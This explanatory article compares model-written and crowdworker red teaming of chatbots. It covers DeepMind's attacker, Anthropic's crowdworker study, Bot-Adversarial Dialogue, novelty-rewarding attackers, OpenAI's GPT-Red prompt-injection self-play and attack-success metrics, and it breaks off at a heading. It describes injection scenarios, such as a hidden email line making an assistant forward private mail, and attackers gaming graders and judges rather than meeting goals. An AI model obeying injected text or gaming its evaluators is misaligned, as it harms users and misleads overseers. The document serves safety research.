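# Language-model and crowdworker red teaming of dialogue assistants compared

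## What red teaming a dialogue assistant involves

Red teaming a dialogue assistant means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output in order to find, measure or fix such failures. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Harmful output can be an insult, a leaked phone number, a fake news story or help with a crime, though people disagree about what counts in some of these categories.

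The attacks come from two main sources. A developer can pay crowdworkers to write them. Crowdworkers work per task or per hour through an online platform and usually have no specialist training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used them for the 38,961 attacks it released with Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). A developer can also have a second language model write the attacks, as DeepMind did in Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Both sources are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports tests run before release, lists adversarial testing among the jobs given to crowdworkers and describes several attacker models, which are language models that write attacks.

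### Attacker, target and judge

In every red-teaming exercise, an attacker writes a prompt or holds a whole conversation, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The attacker and the judge can each be a person or a model. In Anthropic's 2022 study, crowdworkers attacked the model and judged the replies to their own attacks. In DeepMind's study, a language model wrote the questions and a harm classifier predicted whether each reply was harmful. The classifier still depended on people, because it was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a 2021 set of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots.

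Mixed arrangements are common too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used automated attacks, one of them by a model that rewrites its own prompts, and people scored the replies from 1 to 5. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of browser assistants, professional red teamers wrote the attacks and a program checked whether they had worked. The attacker's role can also be split between people and a model. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's side of the chat. So "human" and "automated" describe who fills a role, and two studies with different judges may disagree because of the judges rather than the attackers.

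People seldom judge whether a red-teaming attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a classifier, 35 asked a language model for a verdict, 14 searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and 13 used people. Some papers used more than one method. Only five developed their own definition of harm.

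### Two uses for the results

Developers red team an assistant either to find its failures before release or to collect data for training them away. Someone looking for failures may need only one example of each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof", meaning that it shows the assistant can misbehave in a certain way but not how often it does. Training, by contrast, requires a large and varied set of attacks.

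A red-teaming method can be good at finding failures and poor at producing training data. The most aggressive attacker model in DeepMind's study drew an offensive reply with over 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. It had found a real weakness, though training on its output would probably have taught the target to handle only one question. Conversely, an expert who spends a week exposing a single grave failure gives the developer something to fix but almost nothing to train on.

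Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. In the simplest version, the developer collects a fixed set of attacks and trains the target to refuse them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) contrast this with methods that update the attacks as the target improves, one of which generates new attacks four times during training. With some automated attacks, these updates require a great deal of computing for each prompt. A fixed set has a more basic limitation, because the target may learn to refuse those attacks and few others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains brittle when the generated examples cover too few strategies.

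Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a numerical score for it, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, so developers base the score on human judgements. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual sequence. The model first learns to predict the next word of internet text, then to imitate high-quality sample replies. Next, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ganguli and colleagues collected the comparisons during red teaming. After each turn, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. A model trained on those picks gives any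 reply a harmlessness score, where lower means more harmful. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it whenever the classifier labelled the target's reply offensive.

### Attack success rate and its units

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is successes divided by attempts. Deciding what to count is difficult. Suppose four people attack the same assistant, and each tries once for each of five goals, for a total of 20 attempts.

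| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | success | success | success | – | – |
| Ben | – | – | – | success | – |
| Carla | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dev | – | – | – | – | – |

Four of the 20 attempts worked, so the success rate per attempt is 20%. Two of the four people succeeded at least once, so the rate per attacker is 50%. Together, the four people reached four of the five goals, so the rate per goal is 80%. The first rate measures how often a single attempt works, the second measures how many attackers will succeed, and the third measures what share of the outcomes the developer wants to prevent can be produced by at least one attacker.

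In real exercises, the share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one test in Anthropic's 2026 system card, an attacker model from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 7 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios, although a safety filter had redirected most of those requests to an older model.

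The number of tries matters because small chances add up. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one method scored 89% using the best of 392 replies to each request, while its rival scored 31% using a single reply. They then sent undisguised requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a highly random setting, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

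An attacker model can make thousands of tries at a goal while a crowdworker makes a handful, so a success rate per goal reflects the number of tries as well as skill. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two replies at every turn, which gave them two chances each time to get a bad one. The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, so turning those ratings into a success rate requires choosing a cutoff.

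Errors by the judge distort the figure further. Let a be the true success rate of the attacks, h the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is h × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two assistants that each fail on half of all attacks, and a judge that classifies 80% of each assistant's replies correctly. Because h and f differ between the two assistants, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

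When attacks rarely succeed, the second term can be much larger than the first. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic judges to identical replies from two models under one attack, and got success rates per request from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put the rates at 4.2% and 5.0%. The labels behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that the problem is larger for attacks that make many tries. People checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437.

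### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is written in advance, often against another model, and replayed unchanged. An adaptive attack changes in response to the current target's behaviour. Adapting helps because the attacker learns from each reply where the defence holds and where it fails, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out.

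Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally been credited with attack success rates near zero, but most let through more than 90% of the tuned attacks. In a competition with over 500 human participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. These attackers had generous budgets, so the figures show what a determined opponent can do but are little guide to ordinary users. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a smaller gap. Averaged over the defences on one small model, the strongest static attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the strongest adaptive one in 41.8%. The adaptive attacks were run only on 40 cases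 picked for their vulnerability, because running them on every case would have cost too much.

Both people and machines can produce static or adaptive attacks. A crowdworker in a live chat adapts at every turn, and so does an attacker model that reads the target's replies. Prompts from either become static when they are saved and replayed against a later assistant. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks are now a collection of this kind. DeepMind's simplest attacker was static from the start because it wrote half a million questions without seeing any answers. A study that compares a live attacker model with saved human prompts therefore varies both who wrote the attacks and whether they adapt, so the machine's advantage may come entirely from adapting.

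### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get an assistant to break its safety rules. Red teaming includes jailbreaks, but it also covers innocent questions that draw offensive replies, since developers want to know about those too.

Prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions of someone with higher authority over the assistant. In what NIST calls direct prompt injection, the user types the text to override the instructions of the company that built the application. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a web page, document or email that the assistant will later read. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the day's inbox, a hidden line in one message might cause the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same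 channel. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which go against the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against the wishes of the user.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026, including the Gray Swan figures above and a good part of the work by Nasr and colleagues, concerns prompt injection and bears only indirectly on harmful conversation. A program can check whether an email went out, whereas the harm in a reply is often a matter of opinion. An injection also hides in material that the assistant is processing and need not look like anything a person would say in a chat. The general pattern of the search probably carries over, including the advantage of attackers who adapt and the effect of many tries, but the success rates do not.

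### What a comparison has to measure

Crowdworkers and attacker models can differ in more than how often their attacks succeed. Cost is what the developer spends, in wages or computing, for each harmful reply found. Severity is how much damage that reply could do. Coverage is the range of topics and kinds of harm that the attacks reach, and repetition is how similar the attacks are to one another. Naturalness is how closely the prompts resemble what real users would type. Transfer of robustness is whether resistance learned from one source of attacks holds against another, such as whether an assistant trained to resist machine-written attacks also resists those written by people. Researchers have measured these things unevenly. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate, 11 measure how varied the attacks are, and nine assess the quality of the text.

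## The case for attacker models

Supporters of attacker models argue that people cannot write enough attacks. A chatbot accepts an enormous range of inputs, and its developer cannot know in advance which of them will produce a harmful reply. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Perez and colleagues write that paying people to look for such oversights works, but the expense limits the number and variety of failures they find. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of attacks. A developer can make it target a new kind of harm by changing a line of its prompt, and can train it on the attacks that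 worked.

Four years later OpenAI put more weight on training data. Its announcement of an attacker model, *GPT‑Red* (2026), calls human red teaming critical but hard to scale, because the exercises take a long time to design and run and cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that adversarial training needs. In the accompanying technical paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also cite the weakness of training on small, fixed sets of attacks. DeepMind presented its method as a complement to manual testing, and OpenAI also plans to keep using human and outside red teamers.

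### How DeepMind's attacker worked

The target in the 2022 study was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written prompt was placed before each conversation to show the model how to behave. Because the chatbot relied on this prompt rather than on safety training, it was probably an easier target than assistants trained with RLHF.

The attacker and the target were both Gopher, with different prompts. This is an advantage because the attacker has the same information as the target. In one case, the attacker generated a question requesting the email address of a particular publication, which the target had memorised. But outsiders can rarely use a copy of a commercial model to attack it.

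The harm classifier was a smaller Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers counted a reply as offensive when the classifier estimated at least a 50% probability that it was, given the conversation so far. The classifier agreed with the human labels on BAD conversations 84.5% of the time, so where the yields below are low, false alarms may make up a good part of them.

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of producing questions, each of which built on the results of an earlier one.

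**Zero-shot sampling** gives the attacker no examples. The prompt was a heading for a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and Gopher continued the list. The researchers cut the text at the first question mark and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. They chose each word at random from the most likely candidates, which kept the questions fluent but varied. Most were small talk about work, family, romance or hobbies, since the prompt included no instruction to be provocative. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, which is closer to the assistant's failure rate on ordinary questions than to a measure of the attacker's skill.

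For each new question, **stochastic few-shot sampling** added five of the zero-shot questions to the attacker's prompt as examples. They were drawn with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r was the score of the reply to the question and T was 1/10. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. Changing the examples each time helped to keep the new questions varied. The yield rose to 7.7%.

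**Supervised fine-tuning** changes the attacker model itself. The researchers trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, holding back a tenth to check its progress. They went through the data only once so that the attacker would not memorise it. The fine-tuned model's questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

**Reinforcement learning** started from the fine-tuned attacker and rewarded it for each question according to the reply:

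reward = −log(1 − r)

The reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the attacker keeps gaining as the classifier becomes more certain. An output without a question mark earned −3. Left alone, this kind of training tends to settle on a single high-scoring output. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities for the next word have moved. Training minimised a weighted sum:

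loss = α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

A smaller α lets the attacker wander further in search of reward.

| Method | Source of improvement | Replies flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 3.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot | examples in the prompt | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | training on successful questions | 8.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | reward, strong drift penalty | 13.9% |
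| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | reward, medium drift penalty | 27.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | reward, weak drift penalty | 42.3% |

The same chatbot replied offensively to 11.7% of the questions that crowdworkers had written for BAD. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate at which the attacker model elicited offensive replies, but also led to the repetition described earlier.

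The attacker could be smaller than its target. A Gopher model with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the target's size, drew offensive replies with 4.3% of its zero-shot questions and 9.8% of those it wrote from examples drawn at the same T. Lowering T to 1/1000, which favours the most successful examples even more heavily, raised the rate to 13.4%. Some of this gain came from more offensive questions. The classifier rated 4.8% of the model's zero-shot questions as offensive, compared with 36.1% of those it wrote at the lowest T.

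A later experiment with much smaller models suggests that reinforcement learning works best on an attacker that is already fairly good. *No Offense Taken* (2023) applied the same methods with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the attacker. Its zero-shot questions succeeded 1.67% of the time and its few-shot questions 14.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 42.05% to 68.91% when the attacker had first learned from successful few-shot questions, but only from 3.71% to 4.15% when it had first learned from zero-shot questions. An attacker that almost never succeeds receives little reward to learn from.

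### What the volume is for

A developer can use thousands of failures to find where a problem comes from. DeepMind's researchers sorted the 18,444 successful questions into 100 groups with similar wording, and found that the chatbot tended to accept a question's unethical assumptions. They also looked for phrases that often appeared in flagged replies. One phrase led them to an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. A developer could delete the joke from that text before training the next model.

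The one-line prompt also made it easy to change the topic of the questions. When the researchers replaced the heading with one for questions about a person's phone number, Gopher wrote 100,000 such questions. Finding a prompt for a new behaviour usually took a few minutes of reading samples and adjusting the wording. With such prompts, and by searching the replies for copied text, the team found real phone numbers, passages from the training data and hostile remarks about particular groups. Some of these searches needed no harm classifier, because a short program can recognise a phone number.

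### Whole conversations

To look for failures that appear only after several turns, Perez and colleagues had the attacker and the chatbot take turns writing up to eight messages each, with the attacker reading everything said so far. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of four methods. The first used a prompt describing a user who tries to provoke the chatbot without being too unpleasant. The second opened each conversation with one of the earlier zero-shot questions. The third showed the attacker two conversations from BAD in which a chatbot had been offensive many times. The fourth, included for comparison, used the chatbot's own polite prompt for both speakers.

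With all three hostile methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and the chatbot was more likely to reply offensively when more of its earlier replies had been offensive. The researchers concluded that developers should end such conversations as early as possible.

There are at least two explanations for this pattern. A language model continues the text it is given, so a rude reply in the transcript makes another more likely. The attacker may also have found a topic that draws offensive replies and stayed on it. The experiment did not separate these explanations, but could have done so by replacing an offensive reply with a harmless one and continuing from that point. Ending the conversation would help in either case.

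### Limits its authors set

An attacker model reflects the text it learned from, so it writes more about some groups and topics than others. A failure that turns up only a few times among half a million questions may be common among real users. Perez and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, and to write separate prompts for subjects the attacker rarely covers.

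The classifier also makes errors. People can check the replies it flags and throw out false alarms, but nobody is likely to look at the harmful replies it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but also creates more false alarms. The researchers found one bias by accident when they used the classifier to rate the attacker's questions. In BAD, the human always spoke first and was trying to cause trouble, so the classifier had learned to associate opening messages with offence. Putting "Hello" before each question, so that the question came second, cut the number flagged by a factor of 3.5.

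A developer must also think of a harm before building a classifier for it, and a hate-speech classifier will not detect misinformation. Perez and colleagues did not claim that their method would find every critical oversight. They also warned that outsiders could use language models to attack commercial chatbots at scale, and would need only one success. They saw the developer's advantages as unlimited queries, access to the model's internals and training data, and the chance to fix failures before release. They suggested that developers might eventually train the attacker and the target together, so that each improves against the other.

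### Rewarding novelty

Ordinary reinforcement learning pays an attacker for success and for nothing else. Once the attacker has found a prompt that works, it has no reason to look for another. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that a heavier drift penalty was a poor cure, because it holds the attacker close to a starting model that writes varied prompts but few successful ones. Choosing words more randomly helped somewhat. Their own remedy was to pay for novelty directly, by training the attacker to maximise the average value of

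R(y) − β × KL − λ_E × log π(x) + λ_1 × B_1(x) + λ_2 × B_2(x)

Here R(y) is the classifier's score for the target's reply y, and β × KL is the drift penalty. In the next term, π(x) is the probability the attacker assigned to its own prompt x, so less predictable prompts get a higher reward. B_1 and B_2 compare x with all the prompts the attacker has written during training. B_1 falls when x shares many runs of words with them, and B_2 falls when x is similar in meaning, as measured by a second model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. A repeated prompt therefore gets a lower reward even if it still works. The λ weights set how much each kind of novelty counts, and people have to tune them so that the attacker does not favor novelty over success.

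Hong and colleagues tested the reward terms separately and found that rewarding unpredictability raised variety only slightly, while the two terms that compare new prompts with old ones raised it more. Against two instruction-following models, the full reward also produced more successful prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because the attacker explored more widely before converging.

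Their most striking result concerned Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF and which had given no toxic replies on an earlier benchmark. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labelled toxic. The published examples make this less impressive. In one, the model denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave that reply a 51% probability of being toxic. In another, a user asks about becoming a doctor and the model answers that a language model cannot become one, which scored 94%. These replies are confused, but few people would call them toxic, and the 196 may include many more like them.

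At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work in two. A language model first produced a long list of specific goals, some of them invented and others extracted from prompts that human red teamers had written for Anthropic. For each goal it also wrote a yes-or-no question with which a judge model could check the reply. The attacker then learned to reach the goals, making several attempts at each while reading its earlier ones. Its reward was a product:

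R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The terms are multiplied, so the attacker cannot make up for a very low score on one with a high score on another. The example keeps each attack near its assigned subject. To measure how much each attack differed from earlier attempts, the researchers removed the part of its numerical representation that reflected its goal, leaving mostly its style. The brevity term was needed because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

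The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded in 96% of attempts, but its attacks were almost identical. The novelty method of Hong and colleagues averaged 69%, with very large differences between training runs, and the full OpenAI method reached 79% with much more varied attacks. However, when the researchers checked whether a reply met the specific goal assigned to the attacker, the versions of OpenAI's method that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and a simpler version 15%. Satisfying the moderation classifier was easier, so the attackers mostly learned to do that instead. On prompt injection, where meeting the goal was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

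Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that learns from an automatic judge may find weaknesses in the judge instead of the target, and that the score rises either way.

### Attackers for any goal

An attacker model that has learned to provoke insults may be useless for finding other failures. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), which NVIDIA published in April 2026, presents a method for training an attacker that accepts any goal a developer can describe. The researchers gave a large language model a description of each goal, and it generated specific examples, ways of disguising the request and criteria for judging success. They used this material to build 36,220 training prompts for the attacker, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B. During training, the attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for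 a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training, up from 33.9% before training. On new kinds of goal, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, up from 20.87%. An attacker trained only against Qwen3-8B did better on these, at 37.8%. A language model judged the familiar goals using generated criteria, while conventional detection programs that were not used in training judged the new ones. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect what the attacker learned about the language model's style of judging, so the smaller gain on new goals is better evidence of a general skill.

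Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding variety. Some runs produced attackers that were more varied and more successful on new goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the large model had altered the goal while elaborating it, so the attacker pursued something the detection program did not check.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, follows the suggestion that attacker and target should train together. OpenAI had already described a trained attacker for its web browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Anthropic has a related system, Anvil. According to Skye and Eam's *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (2026), Anvil uses Claude to look for jailbreaks in Anthropic's models and to design better safeguards.

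GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run that anyone has published. Most of the training concerned prompt injection. The method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models learn from the same contests. Each round goes as follows:

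1. The training program selects a task, such as answering a question from a set of documents, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack stays within the rules. An attack that breaks them earns 0.
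5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must finish the task because otherwise it could become safe by doing nothing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with the same problem in ordinary conversation by mixing harmless requests with the attacks and rewarding the defender for answering the harmless ones helpfully.

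GPT-Red tests draft attacks with a tool that sends them to the defender and returns what the defender did, along with comments from judge models and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can then revise the attack and try again. To measure how much this feedback helps, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker without self-play training a fixed number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise after each answer than when it had to write every attempt independently, and the difference grew with the number of queries. In one exercise, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Real attackers can also send repeated queries, but they often cannot see the defender's internal probabilities, so they may be unable to reproduce some of GPT-Red's successes.

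The validity checks keep GPT-Red from winning through access that no outsider has, such as rewriting a file that only the user can edit. For jailbreaks, they also reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, and conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Attackers persistently look for such loopholes. In one exercise, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

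Using several defenders is meant to keep the attacker from repeating itself. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker benefits from identifying which one it is facing. The researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. Training the defenders at the same time also pushes the attacker to vary its approach. Its success rate dropped whenever a defender learned to block a type of attack, and recovered when it found another. Over time, its attacks changed from crude orders to ignore earlier instructions to elaborate forgeries of the defender's own reasoning.

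Updating the defender during training is probably not enough by itself to keep an attacker's attacks varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that these updates delayed the narrowing of attacks, but that the benefit had disappeared by the 24th round of training.

Training produced an attacker, GPT-Red, that was better than the original GPT-5.5. On ten data-theft tasks not used in training, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones, then stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. In a reconstructed prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than human red teamers had. OpenAI used its attacks to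 make GPT-5.6 more resistant.

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, because the skills that make it useful for testing would also help criminals. The company values self-play mainly because it should keep improving. A more robust assistant is a harder opponent and so trains a stronger attacker, whose attacks can then train the next assistant. So far the evidence comes mostly from prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that unfold over several turns, which matter most for a dialogue assistant.

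## The case for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers routinely hold conversations of several turns, a format in which GPT-Red had little training. When the assistant refuses, they guess why and try another approach. Supporters of human red teaming cite this ability to adapt first, although some attacker models now have it too.

Another argument for crowdworkers is that the adversaries an assistant will meet are people. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that people are more profane and aggressive with chatbots than with each other. According to older studies, one in ten conversations with a chatbot may contain unprovoked abuse. Training data taken only from conversations between people contains little of this behaviour, so Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to produce it.

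People also bring their own ideas of harm, whereas an attacker model needs a classifier or a written goal. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each crowdworker decide what it meant. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that red teaming depends largely on individual perspectives, because the harm in a reply varies with its use and context. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who are the targets of stereotypes attacked language models. The researchers call them "experts by experience", as distinct from "random crowdworkers". If such experience matters, a developer has to consider which people to hire as well as how many.

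### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

BAD was the first large collection of conversations in which people set out to provoke chatbots. Facebook researchers described it in a preprint, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), and then in the 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues. In an earlier project, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for safe ones, but the project didn't involve a chatbot.

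Each BAD conversation had 14 messages. After every reply from the bot, the worker estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe, choosing from almost nobody, under 10%, under half, and half or more. At least three other workers then checked the labels. The finished set has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. The bot gave at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations.

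The workers attacked nine chatbots, most of them versions of Facebook's BlenderBot. The standard version, with 2.7 billion parameters, gave offensive replies 29.4% of the time. DialoGPT, a smaller Microsoft chatbot, did so 46.6% of the time, and two versions of BlenderBot with a new safety classifier did so about 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the bots, because the workers' skill and experience varied during data collection.

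That variation is evidence that people adapt. Xu and colleagues estimated that the odds of the independent raters judging a reply offensive rose by about 15% with each message. At that rate, the odds are roughly five times as high for the bot's last reply as for its first. The researchers suggest that workers were discovering the particular bot's weaknesses. However, DeepMind found a similar rise when a language model did the attacking, and the BAD workers' messages also became more offensive as conversations went on. Some of the increase may therefore come from the bots continuing an increasingly offensive transcript.

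The odds of an offensive reply also rose by about 4% with each further task a worker completed, even after the researchers allowed for successful workers tending to take on more tasks. Telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics and avoid obvious profanity raised those odds by about a fifth, and lowered the odds that the worker's own message was offensive by about 30%.

The researchers trained a new safety classifier on the conversations and used it to check both users' messages and BlenderBot's replies. If it flagged either, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. Human judges then rated replies to 180 excerpts from BAD conversations held out of training. The share of safe replies rose from 55% without the classifier to 94.4% with it, and people found the safer bot about as engaging. Similar systems with classifiers trained on older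 data reached at most 83.9%. Xu and colleagues also trained BlenderBot itself to change the subject, and 78.3% of its replies were then safe.

Most of the classifier's improvement seems to have come from the workers' hostile intent, and less from the context of the earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues scored classifiers with F1, which is out of 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. On BAD conversations, the best classifier trained without BAD scored 61.5. Training on single BAD messages, without the earlier messages, raised the score to 78.3, and including the earlier messages raised it only to 80.8.

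The 94.4% was also measured against static attacks. Using the same fixed excerpts for every chatbot makes the comparison fair, but nobody probed the improved bot for new weaknesses. The excerpts also came from the same kind of crowdworker as the training data. Xu and colleagues add that their labels reflect the views of English-speaking annotators in the United States.

Other developers adopted similar tasks. Google asked people to provoke an unsafe reply from its chatbot LaMDA on every turn of a conversation of five to ten exchanges, and to move on if nothing had worked after ten, according to the instructions reproduced in *LaMDA* (2022). BAD is still in use. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the datasets for a public challenge on evaluating chatbots.

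### How Anthropic ran its study

Anthropic's study was larger than BAD and used stronger models. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States carried out the 38,961 attacks. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid for each set of five conversations, and 17 through Upwork, where it paid by the hour.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave workers open-ended instructions to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", along with a short list of example topics. They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a sentence or so about the planned attack. The researchers asked for four turns but set no strict limit, and most conversations lasted between one and four.

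Crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn, and their choices supplied the training data for the harmlessness score. Seeing two replies also almost doubled their chance of catching a rare failure. For example, if 5% of replies are harmful, at least one of two independent replies will be harmful 9.75% of the time.

Anthropic assigned workers at random to four types of assistant model without telling them which type they were talking to.

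- The **plain language model** saw one example conversation, which showed it how to take the assistant's part.
- The **prompted model** saw 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Rejection sampling** had the prompted model write 16 replies. A second model gave each a harmlessness score, and the worker saw the two least harmful.
- The **RLHF model** started as the prompted model, and Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train it towards replies that scored well.

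Rejection sampling and RLHF both depend on the scoring model, but they use computation at different times. Rejection sampling needs no further training of the assistant but has to generate 16 replies for every turn. An RLHF model takes a lot of computation to train, but can then answer with a single reply.

Each type came in three sizes, and the attacks fell on them very unevenly:

| Model type | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
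|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because Anthropic needed its replies to train the scoring model. An average over the whole dataset therefore reflects this lightly protected model more than the better-defended ones. Only a fifth of the attacks were on RLHF models, the type closest to later commercial assistants.

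### What the attacks showed

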